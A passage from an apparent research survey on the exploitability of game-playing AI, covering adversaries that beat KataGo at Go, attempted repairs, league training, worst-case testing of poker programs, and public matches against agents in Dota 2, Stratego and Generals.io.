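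The nine rounds made the victim harder to beat when it searches more, but they may not have made it safe even then. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the victim still had a weakness at that level. A plateau doesn't prove that an adversary has reached its limit, because the original cyclic adversary also seemed stuck before it learned to beat deep search.

An adversary with 600 visits searches more than a victim with 512, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether the extra search explained the wins. They used the gift adversary and the two that attacked the final victim. When they cut the adversaries to 64 visits and left the victims at 512, the adversaries still won 55% to 91% of games. Without any search, the adversaries won 13% to 29%.

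The repair made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim's estimated rating was 107 points below that of the network it started from, which won 66% of the games between them. This creates another cycle: the original adversary beats the unrepaired network, which beats the repaired one, which beats the original adversary. A rating list would put the unrepaired network first of the three, although it loses 97% of its games to the original adversary.

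### What an attack costs and what a defence costs

The table gives the main results. The last column compares all the computing power behind the adversary, including the versions it started from, with all the computing power behind the victim. The first two rows show the unrepaired network for comparison. (Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher cost for KataGo's training than Wang and colleagues did, which lowers the original adversary's share from 14% to 10%.)

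| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, unrepaired | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022 network, unrepaired | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Cyclic, fixed shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Cyclic, large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
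| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Stopping a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, the victims' training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim learned its defence in 8 GPU-days, and the adversary then trained for 1,195 GPU-days to get around it.

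Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, although these figures seem to favour the defender. The defender needs the attacks as training material, so its effort includes finding them too. It also has to find and stop every attack, while an outside attacker needs to find only one that works.

The repairs have still increased the compute needed to train an attack. The large-ring adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, including its predecessors, compared with 2,223 for the original, and was still less effective against deep search. But anyone who already has a good adversary can adapt it in a few hundred GPU-days, and all these figures are upper limits, since a better training method might find an attack with less compute.

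The attackers also had the advantage of training against a victim that didn't change. Tseng and colleagues suggest a program that keeps updating while an adversary tries to learn its weaknesses, but they did not test one.

### Is the network's design to blame?

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. The explanation is plausible because a ring can stretch across much of the board. Every program on which Wang and colleagues had tried the attack probably also used a convolutional network.

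To test it, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network whose layers can relate any part of the board directly to any other. Like KataGo, the program learned from self-play, but only from games between transformers. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at about 32,768 visits. Using 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after mishandling a notoriously difficult opening.

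The transformer had the same weakness. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting. These results are evidence about what causes the flaw, but they don't show that an attack needs little compute. The adversary's extra training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for all of the transformer's training.

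A position on a small 11×11 board isolates the flaw. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. At equal strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable. Network design may therefore have some effect, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

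A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers gave a larger improvement. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on a million games by strong human players. They took 24 positions from the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo, in which a ring had already formed, and had the adversary play from each one 30 times. The adversary won 70% of these games against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games, and 24% against the mixed network.

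This shows that a network's design can affect how well it judges rings. But the adversary was trained to beat KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against their network. Their test therefore covered only an adversary that can't adapt, and KataGo's developers had already largely solved that part of the problem.

### Why one repair does not cover the next variant

If convolution isn't the cause, self-play may be. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself has little reason to explore. Neither copy tries to build a ring, so neither learns to judge one, and the program can develop habits that its training never tests.

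The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that self-play is not the whole cause. Their purely convolutional network was trained on human games, and it also lost most of the ring positions. Rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so the weakness may come from having too few of them in the training data. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the repaired networks were trained on many rings and still lost to new ones.

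Wu's explanation is that rings vary in too many ways. A ring may be large or small, and its eye (an empty space that the group surrounds) may be large, small or missing. The stones inside may be safe, dead or undecided, each group may have many liberties or few, and there may be another ring inside the first. Ten such features with three possibilities each would combine in 59,049 ways. Other fights in Go vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An adversary probably finds one or two kinds of ring that work and keeps using those, leaving many others undiscovered.

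This account fits the experiments well. Training on one kind of ring protects against that kind and its close relatives, but the next adversary uses a different kind. The account would also explain why the defence against each attack took so little training. It does not explain why people, who see few rings, can apply one simple idea to all of them.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in ring positions and in nearly identical positions without a ring. They found a clear difference at layer 26, in a few of the channels where the network stores what it has computed about the board, and no comparable pattern in earlier layers. A network with extra training on rings differed from the older one in much the same channels, so the training seems to have changed mainly how the network responds to rings. This is consistent with a patch that applies to particular shapes, but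 it doesn't establish what those channels compute.

The gift attack does not involve rings, so completely fixing the cyclic flaw would still have left KataGo exploitable. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and they recommend looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks.

The gift and cyclic attacks succeeded only on boards of at least 11×11, and some only on larger ones. Wu thinks KataGo has tentatively solved 8×8 Go, at least along the main lines of play. The adversaries did win some games on 7×7 and 8×8, but by ordinary play as Black, probably because the points added to White's score were set too low. The absence of gift and cyclic wins on these two sizes fits the theory that a perfect player cannot be exploited, but it is weak evidence because they made up only 1.4% of the adversaries' training games.

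### Training against many opponents

If self-play leaves gaps because the program plays only itself, training against a varied set of opponents might fill them. The theorem behind the spinning-top hypothesis guarantees progress when the set is complete enough, but it doesn't guarantee that a set that complete will be practical to train against.

Czempin and Gleave tested this in two simple games. One was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The researchers trained an agent against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. These opponents differed only in their random starting settings, and each trained for as long as the agent did. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the finished agent.

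An adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to win more often than it lost against agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps. It needed almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents. But training 80 opponents as well as the agent takes 81 times as much computing power as self-play, and adversaries that kept training eventually beat the agents trained this way too. Self-play agents varied widely, and some resisted every attack. On average, adversaries even got worse against self-play agents with longer training, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to instability in the adversaries' learning.

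In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. Adversaries succeeded only after the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. These can confuse an imperfect player, though a perfect one would ignore them. Training against two opponents protected the victim as well as training against 16. An adversary facing such a victim had to train for at least as long as the victim had to get ahead, and even after twice as long its advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game offers, and Simple Push has only a handful.

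They argue that delaying an attacker can be worthwhile when the defender can limit how often the attacker plays against the program. The delay is less useful if the attacker can download a copy and train against it for as long as necessary.

The league that trained AlphaStar for StarCraft II goes further by training some opponents specifically to find weaknesses. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes three kinds of agent in the league. Main agents play against themselves and all earlier members of the league. League exploiters train against all earlier members, and main exploiters look for the best response to the main agents. Like the Go adversaries, the main exploiters look for weaknesses, but they do so during training, so the main agents can learn from their attacks.

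Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared a league of this kind with other methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. They took the highest-rated agent from each method, fixed its strategy and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each player starts on the left or right of the screen, so the results come in pairs:

| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (against left / right) |
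|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Opponents drawn equally from all past versions | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Opponents drawn from an equilibrium of past versions | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| The game's built-in player | 1395 / 1541 | not tested |

Compared with two agents learning together, league training used roughly 14 times as many training steps and raised the rating by 600 points on the left and about 340 on the right. Yet exploiters beat the league's agents almost as often as the others on the left, and slightly more often on the right. Most of the differences in exploitability are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. An agent trained only against the built-in player lost 99% of its games to an exploiter, so the other methods helped a little.

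A snapshot of the league during training shows the same pattern as the nine rounds in Go. The main exploiter on the right beat all earlier versions of the left-hand main agent, while that agent's current version beat every opponent except the main agent on the right. League training had taught the agent to stop the exploiters it had faced, but a new one could still beat it. Li and colleagues found that a human could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

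However, none of these agents was superhuman. The built-in player was rated higher than most of them, and higher than all of them on the right. An exploiter that beats a mediocre agent may be the better player, so these results don't establish that weaker specialists can beat a strong league-trained agent. The results also come from a far smaller effort than AlphaStar's, and a larger league with more exploiters might leave fewer weaknesses.

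## Calculating the worst case in poker and in solved games

A trained adversary may win far less from its victim than a best response would. In small enough games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. In solved games, it can also compare each of a program's moves with perfect play.

### Exact best responses

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. To find the best response to a fixed strategy, a computer works backwards from the end of the hand. At each decision, the exploiter knows its own cards, the public cards and the bets so far, but not the opponent's cards. The computer therefore weights each pair the opponent could hold by how likely the fixed strategy was to bet as it did with that pair. It then chooses the action that wins the most on average, given the best choices it has already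 found for later decisions.

An exact worst case is hard to calculate in games with many decision points. Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second in Leduc poker. The calculation is barely feasible in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet and there are about 10^14 decision points. Nobody can do it for no-limit hold'em, which has about 10^160, or for Go, which has more. Unlike Go, poker has a version that people play, limit hold'em, that is small enough for a computer to cover completely.

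Researchers usually report poker results in mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g to an opponent who always bets, because the player's compulsory bet alternates between one big blind and half a big blind.

In 2011, Michael Johanson and colleagues calculated exact best responses for limit hold'em, which showed that head-to-head results were a poor guide to the worst case. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls the relationship between the two indiscernible.

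The main way to find strategies with low exploitability is counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, in which a program plays against itself over many rounds. For every action at every decision, the program keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much more it would have won by always taking that action there. In the next round, it chooses each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to its regret.

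In rock-paper-scissors, if a player who chooses uniformly faces an opponent who slightly favours rock, only paper has positive regret, so the player switches to always playing paper. The opponent's regret for not playing scissors then grows, and the two may keep cycling through the moves. But their average strategies over all the rounds approach an equilibrium, as they do in every two-player zero-sum game. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) notes that a program must track this average because its latest strategy doesn't converge. Basic self-play can cycle forever because it keeps only the latest strategy.

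In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of CFR to build Cepheus, a program for limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016) report in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that its strategy took more than 900 processor-years to compute and fills 11 terabytes. A best response would win slightly less than 1 mbb/g from Cepheus. Someone playing that best response at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands and expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead. Luck alone could plausibly explain a lead of that size, so Bowling and colleagues consider the game essentially solved.

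### Testing no-limit programs with a local best response

No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size, which makes it far too large to solve in this way. For many years, the best programs solved a simplified game of around 10^14 situations, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as a bet equal to the pot. If an opponent bet some other amount, the program had to treat it as one of these sizes.

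Lisý and Bowling devised a cheap test of such programs, called local best response. The tester needs access to the program's strategy, so that it can look up how often the program would take each action with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then plays ordinary hands as follows:

1. At the start, it treats every pair the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.
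3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning if nobody bets again, by running through all the public cards that could still come.
4. For each bet it is considering, it calculates how often the program would fold, and how often it would beat the hands that don't fold.
5. It takes the action with the highest average winnings, assuming no betting after that. If every alternative to folding loses money, it folds.

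For example, suppose the pot holds ten big blinds and the tester has a 40% chance of winning. Checking, which means passing the turn without betting, is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. Now suppose that a bet of ten would make the program fold half the time, and that the tester would win 30% of the time against the remaining hands. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 big blinds,

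so the tester bets, although it will usually lose if the program calls.

The tester plays legal poker, so its winnings, apart from luck, are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table gives the tester's winnings in mbb/g over 100,000 hands per program. For comparison, it includes a player who always folds. In the last two columns, the tester only called or checked until the third round of betting.

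| Program | Tester may only fold or call | Tester may also bet the pot or everything | Tester has 56 bets to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes all cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| Always folding | 250 | 750 | 750 |

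All four competition programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, in time. They expected it to be highly exploitable because its makers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk space limit.

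These figures don't mean that folding is a better way to play, because anyone who bets can take 750 mbb/g from a player who always folds, while the tester's profits depended on knowing exactly how each program would play every hand. The tester also calculates a different strategy against each program, so it doesn't count as a single strategy in a cycle. Lisý and Bowling did not measure how the strategy that beat Slumbot would do against other players, so their results show that Slumbot is exploitable but not that a weaker player can beat it.

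Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. The tester won thousands of mbb/g even when it used only bets that were in the programs' simplified games, so unfamiliar bets don't explain those losses. The program in the table's fifth row doesn't group hands, but its simplified game has only two bet sizes, pot and all-in. (It also played with half the usual number of chips.) An exact best response restricted to those two sizes wins only 90 mbb/g from it. With other bet sizes available, the tester won 2,403 mbb/g. A strategy can therefore be close to perfect within its simplified game and still lose heavily to bets that the game left out.

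### DeepStack and the meaning of a failed attack

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built, computes its strategy during play instead of storing a complete one. On each turn it applies CFR to the current situation, usually to the end of the betting round, and a neural network estimates what every possible hand would be worth after that. The program also records how much the opponent should be able to win with each hand, so that a new calculation doesn't offer the opponent more than the previous one did. It starts each calculation from the actual pot, so it never has to treat an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one.

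In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). Professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable margin. After a correction for luck, the estimate was 486, give or take 40. DeepStack finished ahead of all eleven players who completed the requested 3,000 hands, though its lead over the best one was small enough to be luck. Claudico, an earlier program that relied on a simplified version of the game, had lost to professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015.

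Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack and lost at least 350 mbb/g to it in every setting. Moravčík and colleagues say that this doesn't prove DeepStack flawless, and Lisý and Bowling's own tests show that the method can overlook a real weakness. Against the program that distinguishes all cards, local best response lost 536 mbb/g when it could bet only the pot or all its chips, although an exact best response with the same choices would have won 90 mbb/g. The method looks one action ahead and assumes that the betting then stops, so it can miss any exploit that takes longer to set up.

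The tester can make worse choices when it has more options. When it could use all 56 bets from the first round, it won 619 mbb/g from the 2013 Hyperborean, compared with 5,062 when it waited until the last two rounds to use them. Betting heavily at the start made Hyperborean fold hands in which it would later have made larger mistakes.

Moravčík and colleagues also prove a theorem about their method. If the network's estimates are wrong by less than ε and each calculation runs for T rounds of CFR, then

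exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee requires the program to consider every legal bet. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only two or three sizes and betting everything, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the theorem. The evidence that it is hard to exploit is therefore the failure of one kind of attack, which beat every older program they list.

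### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on shortcuts that only make sense in poker, but the adversaries that Timbers and colleagues trained can attack a program in almost any two-player zero-sum game.

Timbers and colleagues first trained agents for Leduc poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice with a standard learning method that isn't known to produce safe strategies. A best response wins an average of 2.39 chips per game from the Leduc agent, slightly more than it would win from a player who acts at random. The adversary won 2.23 chips, or 93% of the maximum, and it won 97% of the maximum in Liar's Dice. Near-equilibrium play won only 30% of the available winnings from the same Leduc agent, so match results alone would make the agent seem much less flawed than it is.

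Where the worst case can be calculated exactly, training an adversary to find it takes far longer. In Leduc poker, the adversary took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact method. In chess and Go, where there is no exact method, each experiment used 68 of Google's specialised AI processors for a day.

In Go, the adversary beat a copy of AlphaZero with a scoring exploit like the later pass attack on KataGo. Searching longer made the copy harder to exploit, but it was still exploitable. In one case, the copy passed even though search had lowered its estimate of the value of passing from a certain win to 0.23.

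A learned adversary can also win much less than the best possible response would in a large game. Milec and colleagues developed a method that searches a limited distance ahead, like DeepStack, but calculates a response to one known opponent. In full no-limit hold'em, it won significantly more from Slumbot than a learned best response did.

### What strong match results guarantee

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains that Libratus combined the two approaches. In the early rounds it followed a strategy calculated in advance for a simplified game, and later in the hand it solved the remaining game afresh, with a small selection of bet sizes. Recalculating can repair mistakes near the end of a hand, but it can't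 undo errors the early strategy already made. The match is strong evidence that Libratus played better than those four people, but it doesn't measure how much a best response could win. Nor does Pluribus's record at six-player poker, where equilibrium play isn't safe even in theory.

Many poker players study with solvers, programs that calculate an approximate equilibrium for a situation the user describes. A solver can give a precise error figure, but the figure applies only to the game that the solver was given. If the user enters two bet sizes, a small error means that an opponent who also uses those two sizes can gain little. An opponent who bets other amounts could gain far more, as with the program that lost 90 mbb/g in its own game and 2,403 outside it.

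GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, has a program that calculates its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 194 mbb/g, over 150,000 hands in 2022. It puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The company was testing its own product, and the figure is a match result rather than a worst-case loss. Local best response won 4,020 mbb/g from the 2016 version of Slumbot, about 20 times as much. GTO Wizard's program can therefore be much better than Slumbot and still reveal only a small part of Slumbot's weaknesses.

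The company now lets researchers test their own programs against this opponent. Provost and colleagues explain that the benchmark detects only some kinds of mistake. It penalises actions that lose money against an equilibrium player, but it doesn't penalise a program for overusing an action that such a player would sometimes take. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, for example, would go undetected. Provost and colleagues also write that their program's exploitability is close to zero, but they give no measurement to support this.

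The best language model that Provost and colleagues tested in early 2026, GPT-5.3 with its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, about as much as Slumbot had lost in 2022. They still think the language models are probably highly exploitable, because the models seldom vary their play with the same hand and the models' bets reveal which cards they hold.

### The price of specialising

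A best response to one strategy can itself be highly exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* measures this in Leduc poker, where the worst possible strategy loses about 6.1 chips per hand to an opponent playing the best response to it. Among exact best responses to 24 flawed opponents, the most exploitable loses about as much when an opponent plays the best response to it.

The best response to a nearly perfect opponent can still be extreme. Against a perfect player, several actions are often equally good. If the opponent has a slight bias, one of those actions becomes slightly better, and the best response is to choose it every time. In one comparison, the full best response to the least biased opponent was the most exploitable strategy, at 3.01 chips per hand. The Go adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs shows the same pattern on a much larger scale.

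*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) describes equilibrium play as playing not to lose and a best response as playing to win. A restricted Nash response is a compromise between them. It is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game, where the opponent must follow a given model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The player doesn't know which applies. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

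Suppose the model is an opponent who always plays rock, and p is 0.5. The restricted Nash response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. The table compares it with tossing a coin before each game to decide between constant paper and equilibrium play:

| Strategy | Average gain against constant rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (each move a third of the time) | 0 | 0 |
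| Coin toss between equilibrium and constant paper | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Restricted Nash response | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Constant paper | 1 | 1 |

The restricted Nash response wins more than the coin toss and risks less. It never plays scissors, which lose to rock, but it plays rock often enough to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

The advantage can be much larger in poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* finds that, against one Leduc opponent who calls too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captures 46% of the best response's gain and is 6% as exploitable.

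In practice, a player has to learn the model from the opponent's actions and may get it wrong. The method in this July 2026 paper therefore checks each new strategy before using it:

1. The program starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions.
2. It treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then assumes the smallest bias consistent with that evidence.
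3. It calculates a restricted response to this cautious model.
4. It calculates the exact best response to its own new strategy. If the strategy's exploitability exceeds a limit that the user has set, the program tries a lower p.

The last step doesn't rely on the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its average loss above the limit by more than a small numerical error.

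With its exploitability limited to 0.15 chips per hand, the program gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play by the end of 800-hand matches against the 24 opponents. Exact best responses, calculated with full knowledge of each opponent, gained 1.169. Choosing at random between equilibrium play and a best response to the same cautious model gained 0.227, slightly more than the program. However, one of the resulting strategies had an exploitability of 2.04, nearly 14 times the limit.

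The researchers also tried an opponent that baited the program by playing badly at first and then switching to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 for a version without the limit. In 36,000 test hands across three small games, the program's average loss never exceeded the calculated bound by more than numerical error.

Playing safely meant giving up most of the possible winnings, partly because small biases take a long time to confirm. Among 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions, the program found enough evidence to act against only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. The method also requires calculating an exact best response to each new strategy. This calculation takes about three milliseconds in Leduc poker but is impossible in no-limit hold'em.

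Safety is hard to establish without that calculation. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained an agent that studies an opponent's previous hands. In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from a set of weak players, roughly twice as much as when it couldn't see those earlier hands, and it came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. That last result doesn't limit what a best response could win from the agent, since even a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an equilibrium strategy.

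### Checking moves against a solver

For solved games without hidden information, a solver can identify the best moves in any position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used solvers to test agents trained in the style of AlphaZero, with self-play and tree search, on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every remaining square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

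Kong and colleagues describe the ordinary agents' play as strong, but none of them played a perfect game in the main tests. Each row covers 60 games of self-play from three training runs:

| Game | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |

The first mistake was the opening move in every game of Chomp, and came on average within the first two moves in Connect Four. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the later moves that differ from the solver's choice may still have won.

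On square Chomp boards, the agents matched the solver on every winning turn in the example games. Unlike rectangular boards, square boards have a simple winning method, which is to take the square diagonally next to the top-left one and then mirror the opponent's moves.

Self-play can hide these errors because the opponent, a copy of the same agent, may fail to exploit them. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player still won. Training then teaches the agent that these lost positions are good. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason self-play falls short of perfect play, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

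They then trained another set of agents with the solver's best moves as an additional guide. In Connect Four, the share of matching moves rose to 84.9%, but still no game was perfect. On the 10×11 Chomp board, all 60 games were perfect. When the researchers started from 35 random positions on that board, the agents chose a wrong move in 6 of them.

The perfect games covered only positions the agents reached when playing themselves. An opponent could steer the game elsewhere with moves the agents would never choose. However, some of the six positions may be impossible to reach against an agent that opens correctly. The study covers only two small games, and Kong and colleagues caution against assuming its results hold in others.

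## Open play against the public and professionals

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in games as large as Dota 2 or full-sized Stratego, so much of the evidence about the strongest programs comes from people playing against them. Players who know they face a fixed program can experiment, keep what works and tell others, which could expose weaknesses that an ordinary rating pool misses. The clearest sign of a cycle would be a person or team that wins more than half of its games against the program, rather than a few isolated ones, but loses to people the program beats.

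### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained for ten months, controls all five heroes on a team. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

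In those four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing and sometimes before play had begun. Excluding abandoned games, it lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.0%.

29 teams won at least once, so the other 13 losses were to teams that had already beaten OpenAI Five. The average team played between two and three games. If all teams had played about equally often, with the same small chance of winning each game, the expected number of repeat wins would have been less than one. So the repeat winners probably were better than most teams, played many more games, or found a method that worked more than once.

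The totals can't separate these explanations. A single team may have won 14 times, which would suggest a reliable method, or 13 teams may have won twice each, which would be much weaker evidence of one. At most 31% of OpenAI Five's losses were to teams that had already beaten it, although a team could also have copied another's method. Even a team with several wins may have lost far more games than it won. Establishing a cycle would also require evidence that the repeat winners lose to some team that OpenAI Five beats, such as OG.

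The public also played a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once, so weaknesses that depend on the other 100 heroes or the removed items could not have appeared. OpenAI had modified the program about every two weeks during training and ended training the day after the public event. Players who found a promising method had at most four days to improve it.

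DeepMind's AlphaStar, which trained in a league that included agents trained to find its weaknesses, reached Grandmaster, the top tier of StarCraft II's public ladder, in 2019. A player can reach Grandmaster without being better than the best professionals, so losses to them would be consistent with an ordinary ranking by skill. The rank is also weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against someone who had prepared specifically to beat it.

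### Ataraxos at Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and uses the results to adjust its move probabilities.

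Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran of the championships calls the best Stratego player ever. To give Niemeijer a chance to find weaknesses, Sokota and colleagues said in advance that the program would not adapt, spread the games over three weeks so he could prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this set-up a large handicap for Ataraxos. Ataraxos still won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

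This is good evidence that Niemeijer found no reliable way to win during the match. But one loss in 20 games is compatible with Ataraxos having a true chance of losing as high as about 25%, and a winning method discovered near the end would hardly have affected the total. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship. These games cover more styles of play, but most of the visitors can't have had much time to study the program.

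DeepMind's DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, shows how much such conditions can matter. In 2022, it won 42 of 50 games on a website. Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses or repeat a plan that had worked. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including losses to most of its highest-ranked opponents. The stronger opposition may explain the whole difference, but nobody can now check because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the program's code no longer works.

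Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against people and existing programs, but not against an adversary trained to beat it, so its exploitability is unknown. Their experiments give some reason to run such a test, because when they reduced the randomness of the program's play too quickly during training, the resulting program was often easy to exploit.

Removing the rule that keeps the search close to the network's usual moves lowered the program's rating from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it had without any search. The search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies. Without the rule, it relied too heavily on that network's quirks and chose moves that worked badly against other opponents. The Go adversary's search, which predicts KataGo's replies, has a similar limitation against people.

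Versions of Ataraxos saved during training can be ranked fairly well in a single order of strength. Sokota and colleagues had 22 of them play one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair, and later versions generally beat earlier ones. These versions came from the same training run, so they are probably too similar to show how a very different opponent could do against Ataraxos.

### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

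Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid. Each player's army grows over time, and whoever captures the other's base wins. Players can see only their own territory and the squares next to it. Both players move at the same time, twice a second.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent only against its current self, with no league or exploiters. They ran it unchanged on the public two-player ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with the trial and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated humans, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, are 189–67 and 32–18, including a few games played after the trial.

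The agent's results against people follow their ratings closely:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

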